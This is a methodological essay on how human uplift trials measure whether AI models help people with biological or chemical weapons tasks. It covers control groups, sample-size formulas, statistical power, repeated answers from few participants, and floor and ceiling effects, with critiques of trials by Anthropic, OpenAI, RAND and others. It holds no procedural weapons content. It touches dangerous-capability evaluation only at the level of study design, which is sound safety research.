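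The scenario trial had no control arm but used earlier models as a reference point, which shifts with each new model. Anthropic would have taken notice if graders had judged at least one plan to be both substantially uplifted by the model and credibly executable, with results distinguishable from those of earlier models. No plan met this standard. Requiring a difference from earlier models is a mistake, or at least risky, because a model that is exactly as helpful as its predecessor can never meet that condition, however dangerous the predecessor was.

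### Smaller controls, and imagined ones

For Mythos 5, seven chemists with PhDs used the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports "significant uplift" over the control group but gives no scores, intervals or test, so "significant" may just mean "considerable". With groups this small, a one-sided rank test (which uses only the order of the scores) reaches p < 0.05 only if the model user scores higher in at least 19 of the 21 pairings of a model user with a control participant.

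The result that worried Anthropic most came from an exercise in which every team had the model. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an expert in using LLMs to design a strategy to protect a crop against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams with one, which suggested to Anthropic that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage.

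That may be right, but the exercise could not show how large the advantage would have been without the model. It also had only six teams, so if the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places by chance in one such exercise out of five. When Anthropic ran a similar exercise for Mythos 5.1, with two specialist and three generalist teams, the specialists came out slightly ahead, though graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Both results could occur if the model removed most of the specialists' advantage, or if a moderate advantage remained that such small exercises would often miss.

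Anthropic relied on people's estimates instead of a control arm. Graders estimated that the Mythos 5 teams' work, which took 16 hours, would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI tools. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the corresponding estimates from the November system card, which were 15 working days for work done with Mythos 5.2 and 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. The drop from 72.5 to 15 is not evidence that the model's abilities declined, because the teams worked on different tasks. In the November exercises, 27 of 32 participants thought they could not have finished in time without the model. These opinions are useful, but an internet-only arm would have tested them.

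Anthropic also asked experts who had tried to get dangerous help from two successive models to compare them. Biologists who had tested both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer one as equal or worse. Having the same person judge both models removes differences in talent between groups, so this method needs fewer people than a trial with separate arms. But the experts may misremember the earlier model, and they rated the help they received rather than their success at a task.

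According to MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, most of Anthropic's judgement about that model depends on weaknesses that experts and non-experts found in such sessions. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows these releases closely, agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not cross CB-2, but complains that nobody knows what result would have shown that it did. He writes that "the frog continues to boil" and doubts that Anthropic's methods would catch a sudden jump in advance.

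### Borrowing an old control group

Control arms are expensive, so researchers may want to reuse one from an earlier trial, which statisticians call a historical control. A concurrent control, whose members take part at the same time as the treatment arm, is better because random assignment can only balance groups that researchers recruit together.

Suppose the 30% success rate for the older model comes from a trial in 2025. People have since become better at using chatbots, and new recruits would reach 34% with the older model. Comparing the new model's 36% with the 2025 result gives an uplift of 6 points, when the true difference is 2. The error could also go in the other direction, for instance if the new recruits know less biology. More participants would not fix this error, because it isn't due to chance.

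Models tested in different trials can be hard to compare. Alongside its Mythos Preview results, Anthropic reports an earlier virology trial in which people using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the 6.6 for the newer Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 may have been less helpful, but people in the Opus 4.5 trial could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had only three. Anthropic mentions this as a possible reason for some of the differences. With ten people using each model, the gap could also easily be due to chance.

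The Opus 4.5 trial had its own internet-only arm, so each model can be compared with the controls from its own trial. This removes the effect of anything that helped both arms equally, such as an extra day, but the estimate then includes random error from four groups. Historical controls are most useful when the effect is very large. If novices succeeded 10% of the time in an old internet-only arm and 54% of the time with a new model, a drift of a few percentage points in the control rate would hardly matter.

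### Trials that keep running

A METR essay proposes in-depth trials perhaps twice a year, with ordinary benchmarks covering the releases in between. If a trial finds that a hosted model is more dangerous than the benchmarks suggested, the company can still strengthen its safeguards. The essay acknowledges that this doesn't work for irreversible releases, or when even a few months of higher risk would be intolerable.

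It also suggests a "continuous" trial for periods when decision-makers need constant evidence, in which researchers keep recruiting people as new models appear. They could randomly assign each recruit to the internet only, a permanent older model or one of the current models. They would add an arm for each new release and close the arms of obsolete models. For fairness, they would compare each model with the controls who joined while its arm was open.

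Several models could share the same controls, so this design would need fewer people than a separate trial for each model. The permanent arms would also help researchers detect drift. If the internet-only success rate rose from 10% to 15% over two years, they would know that the recruits or the internet had changed.

According to the essay, adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited the participants, because most costs are fixed. That seems right for the laboratory and staff, but each new arm needs more participants. A continuous trial with 50 people per arm could track the total effect of AI from year to year and would probably detect a 26-point rise, but it could not distinguish a 6-point improvement from none.

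Researchers might get large samples from AI companies' own releases. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that companies often introduce a product to some customers before others, and that researchers could compare people who have the new version with those still waiting. If chance or some technical constraint decides who gets it first, this comes close to a randomized trial with an older-model control, at little extra cost. It could work well for programming or customer service, where employers already record how much people get done. It would be much less useful for weapons-related tasks, which ordinary customers don't attempt and companies try to block.

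## How many participants does an uplift trial need?

The number of participants depends on how often people succeed without AI, how large an improvement the researchers want to detect, and how much risk of error they accept. The size of the improvement is the hardest to choose because nobody knows how much extra help would be dangerous, as OpenAI conceded about its own 2024 trial. Once researchers have picked a figure, they can calculate how many participants they need.

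### From two success rates to a sample size

Each participant either succeeds or fails. If the true success rate is p, one participant's result has a variance (a measure of spread) of p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50%. Averaging over n participants divides the variance by n. The difference between two arms' success rates includes the random error of both, so its variance is the sum of theirs. The square root of that sum is the standard error, roughly how far the observed difference tends to fall from the true one.

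For a result to be significant in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the observed gap has to be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. Statisticians call this number z_α. If the true gap were exactly that large, about half of all trials would miss the bar by bad luck. For 90% power, the true gap has to be another 1.282 standard errors higher (z_β), so that only one trial in ten falls short. The true gap must therefore equal z_α + z_β standard errors. Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of people in each arm:

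n = (z_α + z_β)² [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the control success rate and p₂ is the rate with AI. For rates of 20% and 40%, the first term is about 8.56, the bracket is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40 and the squared gap is 0.04. This gives an n of about 86 people per arm. The standard error is then 6.8 percentage points, and any observed gap above roughly 11 points is significant.

| Control success rate | Success rate with AI | Risk ratio | People per arm | Expected successes among controls |
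|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2.0 | about 2,526 | 25 |
| 5% | 10% | 2.0 | about 471 | 24 |
| 10% | 20% | 2.0 | about 214 | 21 |
| 20% | 40% | 2.0 | about 86 | 17 |
| 40% | 60% | 1.5 | about 103 | 41 |
| 80% | 90% | 1.1 | about 214 | 171 |

The AI doubles the success rate in each of the first four rows, yet the trial needs almost thirty times as many people when the control arm's success rate is 1% as when it is 20%. When success is rare, nearly everyone in both arms fails, and most of the information about whether the AI helped comes from the few who succeed. To detect a doubling, a trial needs roughly 17 to 25 successes in the control arm, which takes more people when success is rarer.

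Detecting a rise in the success rate from 80% to 90% takes as many participants as detecting a rise from 10% to 20%. The first is the same as a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 10%, and the direction of the change doesn't affect the calculation.

The formula is an approximation. *Statistical primer* gives a version that calculates the significance threshold from the average of the two rates, which raises the 86 to 88. Fisher's exact test is more conservative and would require nearly 100. Conventions also matter. For 5% against 10%, with a two-sided test and 80% power, *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* calculates 433 per arm. All these figures also depend on a guess about the control success rate. Hong and colleagues planned for about 75 people per arm because they expected success rates of roughly 19% and 40%.

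The formula also assumes equal arms. Anthropic's chemistry trial of Mythos 5 had seven people with the model and three without it, which gives about as much precision as two arms of 4.2 people. Two arms of five would have been more precise, but not by enough to matter. The formula's n is the number of independent people, so several answers from one participant don't count as several participants.

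### What a trial of a given size can detect

Researchers often start with a budget and ask what they can learn from the number of participants they can afford. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a trial of a given size would detect with a stated power.

When the outcome is a score, researchers usually express the effect in standard deviations, which measure how much scores vary between people in the same arm. For a two-sided test at the 5% level and 80% power, the minimum detectable effect is about 2.80 × √(2/n), where n is the number of people per arm. With 25 people per arm, this is 0.79. *Impact of Sample Size and Its Estimation in Medical Research* recommends a correction for groups smaller than 30, which raises the minimum detectable effect to 0.81. The table uses the same two-sided test and 80% power for both kinds of outcome.

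| People per arm | Smallest detectable difference in scores | Smallest detectable success rate with AI, if 20% of controls succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.32 standard deviations | 73% |
| 25 | 0.81 | 56% |
| 50 | 0.57 | 45% |
| 100 | 0.40 | 38% |
| 500 | 0.18 | 28% |

A difference of 0.8 standard deviations is large. It means the average person with AI outscores about 79% of the controls. A much smaller effect could still worry a government, but a trial with 25 people per arm would probably miss it.

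OpenAI's trial analysed its experts and students separately, which left 25 people in each arm. On the 10-point accuracy scale, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher. An arm of that size gives 80% power to detect a gain of 0.88 points only if the standard deviation of the scores is about 1.1 points or less. For a gain of 0.25 points, the standard deviation has to be about 0.3 points or less.

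### Five people per arm

The formula is unreliable in very small trials, but Fisher's exact test still works because it counts the possible outcomes directly. Suppose a trial has five participants in each arm and three people succeed, all of them in the AI arm. There are 120 ways to choose three people out of ten, and 10 of them put all three in the AI arm, so the one-sided p-value is 10/120, or 0.083, which is not significant. Four successes against none would be significant, because only 5 of the 210 ways to choose four people put them all in the AI arm (p = 0.024).

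With five people per arm, only three results reach significance: 4 successes against 0, 5 against 0 and 5 against 1. A trial this small is unlikely to produce one of them unless the AI turns near-certain failure into near-certain success.

Adding participants who all fail doesn't strengthen the evidence. With a thousand people per arm, four successes against none gives a p-value of about 0.06, slightly worse than with five per arm. If the AI has no effect, each success is about equally likely to occur in either arm, and four coin tosses all come up heads about 6% of the time.

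### Why significant results from small trials are too large

Small trials miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. Suppose an LLM truly raises scores by 0.3 standard deviations and a trial has 25 people per arm. The standard error of the estimate is 0.28, so only an estimate above about 0.55 is significant, and a correct estimate of 0.3 would not be. The trial produces a significant estimate above 0.55 less than one time in five, and those estimates average about 0.7, more than twice the true effect.

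The exaggeration shrinks as power rises. If the true effect were 0.8 standard deviations, the significant estimates from the same trial would average about 0.9. In a trial with only five people per arm, every significant result shows a gap of at least 80 percentage points, whatever the true effect is.

A statistically significant effect in a small trial may still be modest, because chance variation is larger in small trials and may have pushed the estimate past the significance threshold. People often reason that an effect must be strong if even a tiny trial could detect it, which *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* identifies as a fallacy.

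The bias comes from selection. If researchers ran the 25-per-arm trial many times and published every result, the estimates would correctly average 0.3. But people remember the significant estimates, which *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* points out are not representative of all estimates. Secrecy could make this worse. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a revised version of their interview study, that three of the 16 trials they discussed were unlikely ever to be published, for proprietary or security reasons.

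*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* by Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) includes a table of past trials. In Anthropic's 2025 planning trial, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.5 times as high as controls, which the table lists as significant. The ratios for Sonnet 4 (1.7) and Sonnet 3.7 (1.5) were not significant. With groups of eight to ten people, it would be a mistake to conclude that only Opus 4 helps, and 2.5 is probably too high an estimate of its effect. If a larger trial later found a ratio of 1.8, Anthropic might think the danger had fallen when the first estimate had simply been too high.

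### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot trial with five people per arm. All ten were laboratory employees with no experience of hands-on biology. One arm could use the internet and ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model, and the other had the internet alone. The published pilot was more modest than the plan OpenAI announced for its collaboration with Los Alamos, which was to test both experts and novices with GPT-4o and quantify the uplift.

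The task was a routine genetic-engineering exercise with harmless bacteria. It took three days, and each day's work depended on success the day before. Participants had two attempts, and a chemical analysis at the end checked whether the bacteria had made the intended protein.

| Outcome | Internet only | ChatGPT and internet | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.26 |
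| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.50 |
| Analysis confirmed the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.50 |

(The paper's text mentions only one additional control who succeeded on the second attempt, but its totals and individual results show two.)

The uplift is 40 percentage points by the first measure and 20 by the others, and one person's result changes it by 20 points. The 95% confidence interval for the first-attempt difference runs from about −16 to 73 points. Even if the true rates were 20% and 60%, a trial of this size would reach significance only about 14% of the time. A trial would need nearly 30 people per arm to have 90% power with Fisher's exact test.

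Romero-Severson and colleagues say that the pilot lacked power and describe the results only as consistent with uplift. Los Alamos National Laboratory was less careful in *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), where it told the public that the findings "show ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors".

The pilot was more useful for what the researchers observed. While designing the study, they had tried a version of ChatGPT with video and voice as well as text. Volunteers found it distracting and mostly used text instead. It also repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 with its "deep research" mode seemed to fix this, but some answers were then so long that reading them slowed volunteers down.

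A single case like the red button shows, without a significance test, that the failure can happen, and it suggests what to look for in other trials. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, also treats these failures as more important than the success rates, but it calls for larger laboratory studies too.

### Description or power?

Romero-Severson and colleagues go further and argue that uplift studies shouldn't aim for statistical power at all. One reason they give is the variation between participants, though larger samples can handle that. They also argue that regulators and designers don't currently face a "go/no-go" choice that demands one unambiguous answer. They want researchers to give observations of how people use the AI as much weight as the numbers. Such observations could suggest safeguards. For example, if novices depend on a chatbot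 to operate unfamiliar equipment, a company could have its model refuse to give specific instructions for that equipment.

One proposed rule of thumb sets the number of people in the treatment arm at about one divided by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failure. For a determined attacker with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people. The stated aim is to observe successful uplift that happens about 1% of the time.

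This rule doesn't work very well. An attacker's persistence determines how many times one person tries, and it is not clear why that should equal the share of people whom AI helps. If something happens to one person in a hundred, a group of 100 has only a 63% chance of including at least one case, and a 95% chance takes about 300 people. Without a control arm of similar size, researchers also couldn't tell whether the AI had caused a success.

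The claim about go/no-go choices is harder to accept. A company has to decide whether to release a model and whether to add stronger safeguards, and Anthropic made such a decision about Opus 4. A detailed description can explain how a chatbot helped someone, but a company also needs to know how often that happens and how large the effect could plausibly be.

### Planning for an estimate with bounds

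Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, want researchers to plan for 95% power to detect the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern, because false negatives are so harmful in these trials. They also want papers to report effect sizes with confidence intervals. To claim that a model is safe, they say, researchers should show that its effect lies within bounds set in advance.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold improvement as an example of an effect worth detecting. With a one-sided test at the 5% level and 95% power, detecting a rise from 5% to 25% takes about 64 people per arm, and detecting a rise from 1% to 5% takes about 390.

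Requiring a fivefold increase in the success rate is a poor threshold for many tasks. A model that raises the rate from 5% to 20% falls short, despite enabling 15 more people in every hundred to do the task. And if 30% of controls succeed, no model could meet the threshold, since the success rate would have to be 150%. A better threshold would be a difference in success rates, or the number of additional people who could do the task.

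Researchers can also choose a sample size that gives a narrow confidence interval. If 20% of people succeed in both arms, a trial with 25 people per arm estimates the difference to within about plus or minus 22 points. Narrowing this to 10 points takes about 123 people per arm, and 5 points takes about 490. A company that would worry about a 10-point rise learns very little from a trial with 25 per arm, even if the two arms do equally well.

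A large trial can still collect detailed descriptive data. Hong and colleagues logged the searches and chatbot conversations of 153 people and tracked their progress through individual laboratory steps. Romero-Severson and colleagues themselves favour one or a few large laboratory studies, perhaps run by a consortium, to identify where uplift occurs and help researchers build cheaper tests for later models. The slogan "description over power" therefore overstates the disagreement, which is mostly about whether the large study should also produce an estimate that can settle a decision. Paying for hundreds of participants without getting such an estimate would be a waste.

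### Why trials stay small

Money can limit the number of participants, especially when they are experts. Paskov and colleagues interviewed a researcher who studied the use of AI in legal work but recruited law students because practising lawyers' time cost too much. Students are easier to recruit in large numbers, but the trial then estimates uplift for students rather than for practising lawyers.

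Security concerns can also limit the size of biology trials. OpenAI limited its sample because every participant learned something about making biological threats, and it expected to repeat the exercise with new people. It also gave each participant tasks about different biological agents, so that nobody could combine the answers into one usable plan. *STREAM (ChemBio)* adds that some organisations recruit only their own employees or people with security clearances, who may know more than the attackers they are meant to represent. It advises researchers with small samples to state what their study had the statistical power to detect.

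Uplift trials risk spreading dangerous knowledge, but this doesn't clearly favour small trials. Ten trials with ten people each expose as many people as one trial with a hundred. If the small trials use different tasks and scoring systems, which Vaccaro and colleagues complain is common, researchers can't easily combine the results, so they learn much less for the same risk.

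## Can many answers from a few people replace a large sample?

Participants are expensive, so researchers often ask each one for many answers. The extra answers add less information than they appear to, because answers from the same person are not independent. Someone who is clever, diligent or good at searching the web will do better than average on most questions, so fifty answers from one person are partly repeated measurements of the same traits.

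The unit of analysis is whatever researchers count as one independent observation. If they assign people to arms, it should normally be the person. If they assign whole teams, it should be the team, since teammates share ideas and mistakes.

### How much repeated answers are worth

The loss of information depends on the correlation between two answers from the same person, written ρ (rho). If ρ is 0, a person who gets one question right is no more likely than anyone else to get the next one right. If ρ is 1, each person gets every question right or every question wrong, so a second answer from the same person adds no information.

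Suppose each answer has a variance of σ² and each person gives m answers. The variance of a person's total is mσ² from the answers themselves, plus ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ways to pair one answer with another. Dividing by m² gives the variance of the person's average:

(σ²/m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Independent answers would give just σ²/m. The part in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the number of independent answers that would be equally informative.

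Ten people who give 50 answers each produce 500 answers. With ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, so the 500 answers supply about as much information as 85 independent ones.

| People | Answers each | Total answers | Worth if ρ = 0.05 | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 145 | 85 | 32 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 193 | 98 | 33 |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 345 | 263 | 135 |
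| 100 | 5 | 500 | 417 | 357 | 227 |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

If the correlation between answers from the same person is ρ = 0.1, ten people can never supply more information than 100 independent answers (10 ÷ 0.1), however many questions they answer. If they start with 50 questions each, asking them ten times as many adds the equivalent of 13 independent answers. Spreading the original 500 answers evenly over fifty people instead adds the equivalent of 178.

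An analyst who treated the 500 answers as independent would underestimate the standard error by a factor of √5.9, or about 2.4. If five of the ten people had AI and it made no difference, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time would give one about 42% of the time.

### Each participant as their own control

The design effect is this large only when all of a person's answers fall in the same arm. In a within-person design, each participant works both with and without AI, and researchers compare the two sets of answers. A talented person does well in both conditions, so the comparison cancels out differences in talent. If AI helps everyone equally and each of the ten people answers 25 questions with it and 25 without, the 500 answers give as much precision as about 556 independent ones when ρ = 0.1.

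But AI doesn't help everyone equally. Suppose it raises accuracy by 12 percentage points on average, and the gain varies between people with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average gain among ten people then has a standard error of at least 10 ÷ √10, or 3.2 points, however many questions each person answers. The 95% confidence interval extends about 7 points on either side of the estimate.

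A sample of ten people gives an even less precise estimate of how much the gain varies across a population. If their gains have a standard deviation of 10 points, the population's standard deviation could plausibly be between about 7 and 18 points. If one person in twenty can use AI exceptionally well, a group of ten will include no such person about 60% of the time. This is a serious problem in a safety trial, because the few people who gain the most may be more dangerous than the average user.

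Having participants work in both conditions also creates problems. If everyone works without AI first, as Amazon's crossover group did, practice can inflate the measured uplift. Researchers can balance this by varying the order between participants. Carry-over, where the first condition affects performance in the second, is harder to remove. A participant who learns a concept from a chatbot still knows it when the chatbot is gone, which improves the control answers and shrinks the measured uplift. But losing the chatbot may make people give up sooner, as Liu and colleagues found, which would inflate the measured uplift.

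Within-person designs therefore suit short, unrelated questions. They work badly for a long laboratory procedure or an attack plan, because someone who has done the task once is no longer a novice at it.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio trial

Zhang and colleagues used both kinds of design. Ten people answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating from one task to the next between having LLMs and having only the internet. Most had backgrounds outside science and engineering, with degrees in subjects such as English, film and psychology. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds and could program in Python, worked on coding and design problems. Each worked in one condition and typically completed one task.

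| Task set | Group | Tasks | Participants per task | Time limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Form Virology | Technical | 1, in six parts | 15 | 13 hours |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Technical | 3 | 15 | 5 hours |
| World Class Biology | Non-technical | 20 | 2 | 6 hours |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Non-technical | 60 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Non-technical | 40 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
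| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Non-technical | 40 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Non-technical | 28 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Non-technical | 18 | 1 | 4 hours |

These numbers imply about 390 written answers from the ten people, or about 790 if the participant counts are for each arm. If each person had stayed in one condition, 390 answers with ρ = 0.1 would have given only as much information as about 81 independent answers. Alternating between conditions avoids most of this loss. But the order was fixed, so participants could predict which condition came next. A random order would have been safer.

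The LLMs helped on seven of the eight task sets. Average scores rose from 0.051 to 0.277 on the Virology Capabilities Test and from 0.104 to 0.413 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. On most task sets, people with LLMs also improved as they worked, while the controls' scores hardly changed. Both arms were overconfident. When participants said they were 100% confident, they scored about 45% on average with LLMs and about 35% without.

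The coding results depend on far fewer people than took part in the whole study. The largest gap was on one of the three Agentic Bio-Capabilities tasks, where people with LLMs averaged 0.778 and controls averaged 0.167. If everyone either passed or failed, these averages fit 7 of 9 people passing with LLMs and 1 of 6 passing without them. Fisher's exact test then gives a one-sided p-value of 0.035, which would rise to 0.084 with one fewer pass in the LLM group. On another of the three tasks, nobody in either group scored above zero.

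Long-Form Virology, the exception among the eight, also had only 15 people. Its six parts provide about 90 scores, but these are not 90 independent observations. With seven or eight people per arm, a trial can reliably detect only differences of about 1.5 standard deviations or more, so the lack of a significant gap is weak evidence that there was no real difference. The researchers also accidentally left out the instructions for three of the ten grading criteria on the last part, and graded participants on the other seven.

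### What "4.16 times" means

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times more accurate than controls (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This wording is misleading because 4.16 is an odds ratio. After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a gain of about 12 percentage points and a risk ratio of roughly 3.5.

At 5% accuracy, the odds of a correct answer are 5 ÷ 95 = 0.053. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, which correspond to an accuracy of 0.219 ÷ 1.219 = 18%. The same calculation converts the confidence interval to an accuracy of between 12% and 27% with LLMs. If controls had got half the questions right, an odds ratio of 4.16 would have meant a rise from 50% to 81%, or only 1.6 times the accuracy.

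The adjusted 17% is also lower than most of the study's unadjusted results. Novices with LLMs averaged more than 25% on at least six of the eight task sets. The adjusted figure may describe a typical question rather than the average across all questions, and the two can differ a lot when some questions are much harder than others.

The paper does not specify which statistical model produced the 4.16. It does describe the models for a separate analysis of participants' written notes. These are mixed models, which estimate the effect of AI while allowing for differences between people and between questions. The model for a numerical outcome is:

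outcome = average for that benchmark and condition + participant's general level + participant's extra gain from AI + question's general level + remaining error

The third term lets the estimated benefit of AI vary between participants, which matters a great deal with so few people. The researchers dropped this term if the software could not fit the model with it. Without the term, the model treats the benefit as equal for everyone, and the confidence interval will usually be too narrow. Some of the backup methods instead adjusted the standard errors for repeated answers from the same person, but these adjustments are often too small when there are only ten people. Readers don't know which model produced the headline result, so they can't tell whether its interval allows for differences in how much AI helped each person.

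Other details of the analysis are unclear. The researchers say they kept only questions with at least five contributors when they analysed the notes, yet their table lists one or two participants for every written question. The finding that 89.6% of participants with LLMs gave no sign of trouble with safeguards also seems to count some people more than once. The percentages in that table fit 77 units with LLMs and 68 without, but the whole study had 57 participants. The 89.6% is probably 69 out of 77.

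### Experts, and models working alone

Zhang and colleagues had expert scores for four benchmarks, and novices with LLMs outscored the experts on three. The novices scored 0.277 against the experts' 0.222 on the Virology Capabilities Test and 0.413 against 0.310 on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The experts did better on the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, scoring 0.325 against the novices' 0.253. The experts could use any resource except LLMs and colleagues, but had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. Novices had up to 90 minutes on these three tests, so the comparison mixes the effect of AI with the effect of extra time.

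On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, LLMs working alone scored 0.492, almost twice the score of novices who had LLMs. On LAB-Bench, they scored 0.605 and the novices scored 0.422. The models answered these questions from a single prompt, without worked examples. The participants' notes suggest that 83% tried to check what the models told them, which may not have helped people who knew little biology.

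Humanity's Last Exam was the only benchmark on which novices with LLMs clearly beat the models alone. The novices scored 0.278, compared with 0.107 for the average model and 0.211 for the best. The researchers take this as a sign that people add something on open-ended questions. But a few participants found questions online from two of the benchmarks, including this one. The novices' score also matches 5 correct answers out of 18. If the score came from that few answers, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.53, which includes both model scores.

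The main result still stands, because the gains on several written tests are large and point the same way, so they are unlikely to be due to chance alone. Generalizing from these ten people to novices is less well supported. Most of those doing the written tasks were on-site staff, and some participants in the study already had experience of testing language models or writing prompts. The tasks were also entirely digital, whereas Hong and colleagues found no significant gain on their core laboratory tasks.

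### Twelve plans from 36 people

In RAND's 2024 study, the independent units were teams. Mouton and colleagues wrote four scenarios with different fictional attackers, such as a doomsday cult and a private military company. For each scenario, one team of three had only the internet, another had the internet and a chatbot called LLM A, and a third had the internet and LLM B. RAND suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of LLMs. Teams had seven weeks to write an attack plan, and each member could work on it for up to 80 hours.

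Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans, discussed them at a two-day meeting and then gave final scores. The combined feasibility scores, out of 9, were all fairly low.

| Scenario | Internet only | LLM A and internet | LLM B and internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

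Three people who write one plan together have one score, so in effect ρ is 1. The design effect is 1 + 2 × 1 = 3, and the 36 people in this comparison count as 12, one for each plan. Eight judges can score each plan more accurately than one judge can, but they don't increase that number.

The eight plans written with an LLM averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the average of the four written without one (p = 0.64). The 95% confidence interval for this difference, calculated from the plan scores, is about −1.25 to +0.80 points. Mouton and colleagues also compared each LLM separately with the internet alone and found no significant difference for either. Plans written with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher (p = 0.87), and those written with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25).

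Some scenarios were harder than others, so it might be fairer to compare each team only with teams that had the same scenario. But this leaves just four differences to average, and the interval widens to about −1.4 to +1.0 points.

Mouton and colleagues write that their sample could have detected a change of about 1.0 point. That is roughly the smallest observed gap that would have been significant, so the trial would have missed a true effect of that size about half the time. It had 80% power only for true effects of about 1.4 points or more. They also estimate that detecting a 0.22-point difference would take ten times as many teams, but the standard formula, with 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, gives about 33 times as many, or nearly 400 teams.

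Walsh correctly notes that the same difference could have been significant with more participants, but the teams with LLMs did slightly worse. Researchers who found the same gap in a larger trial would have concluded that these chatbots made the plans worse.

Three extra teams, all working on the third scenario with an LLM, showed how much a score depends on who is in the team. Two had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or LLMs, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was highly experienced with LLMs but had no background in biology or operations, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Scores for the three teams that used LLM B on this scenario ranged from 1.25 to 5.24, a spread many times larger than the average difference between teams with and without an LLM.

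The top score is a little inflated. That team started late, and only four judges scored its plan, without the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. According to the chat logs and interviews, the team did well on biology mainly because its members read the scientific literature carefully, so its success doesn't seem to have come from the chatbot.

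Because the teams differed so much from one another, RAND's researchers want future studies to use more teams and to make them more alike, for instance by giving them all the same background information at the start. More similar teams would make a small effect of AI easier to detect, but they would also be less like real attackers, who differ at least as much as these teams did.

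## How do very hard or very easy tasks hide differences between novices and experts?

A trial with many independent participants can still miss a real effect if the task is far too hard or easy for them. A floor effect occurs when nearly everyone fails, with or without AI, which hides differences. A ceiling effect is the same problem when nearly everyone succeeds.

Suppose skill at a task follows a bell curve, and an LLM improves everyone's skill by half a standard deviation. If the task requires average skill, the LLM raises the success rate from 50% to 69%. If the task requires skill 2.5 standard deviations above average, the rate rises from 0.6% to 2.3%. If it requires skill 2.5 standard deviations below average, the rate rises from 99.4% to 99.9%. The LLM improves skill by the same amount in all three cases, but a trial of ordinary size would detect the improvement only in the first.

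On the same task, novices can score near the floor while experts score near the ceiling. The groups may then seem to gain different amounts from AI only because their scores without it were different.

### Where floors and ceilings come from

Researchers often misjudge how hard a task will be. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, very few people in either arm finished the core laboratory tasks, but more than half of the controls managed cell culture. The researchers had expected cell culture to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor.

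A rubric can also hide gains by experts if they start near its maximum score. Suppose novices improve from 4 to 6 on a 10-point scale. If experts start at 9 and improve by the same amount, they can score only 10, so the novices appear to gain twice as much.

Short time limits cause floor effects, because people who needed more time count as failures, while long ones can cause ceiling effects by letting controls catch up. Gupta and colleagues gave participants six hours for a first plan. To correct for the time pressure, they told graders that a real attacker might have weeks or months, and that a plan in bullet points could still score well if its writer could probably have supplied the details. This is sensible, but it may shrink the measured uplift if people with an LLM write everything out and controls get credit for details they never wrote.

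Giving both arms the same source material can hide differences between them, much as a ceiling effect does. This probably happened in the virology design task in the study by Zhang and colleagues, even though neither arm came close to full marks.

### Who gains most depends on the scale

In each row below, AI doubles the odds of success.

| Group | Success without AI | Success with AI | Percentage points gained | Risk ratio | Reduction in failures |
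|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 5% | 9.5% | 4.5 | 1.90 | 5% |
| Students | 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 | 1.33 | 33% |
| Experts | 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 | 1.05 | 47% |

Novices gain most by the risk ratio, students by percentage points, and experts by the proportional reduction in failures. All three groups gain equally by the odds ratio. Each of these correctly describes the same results, so a claim that novices gain most is hard to interpret unless it specifies the scale.

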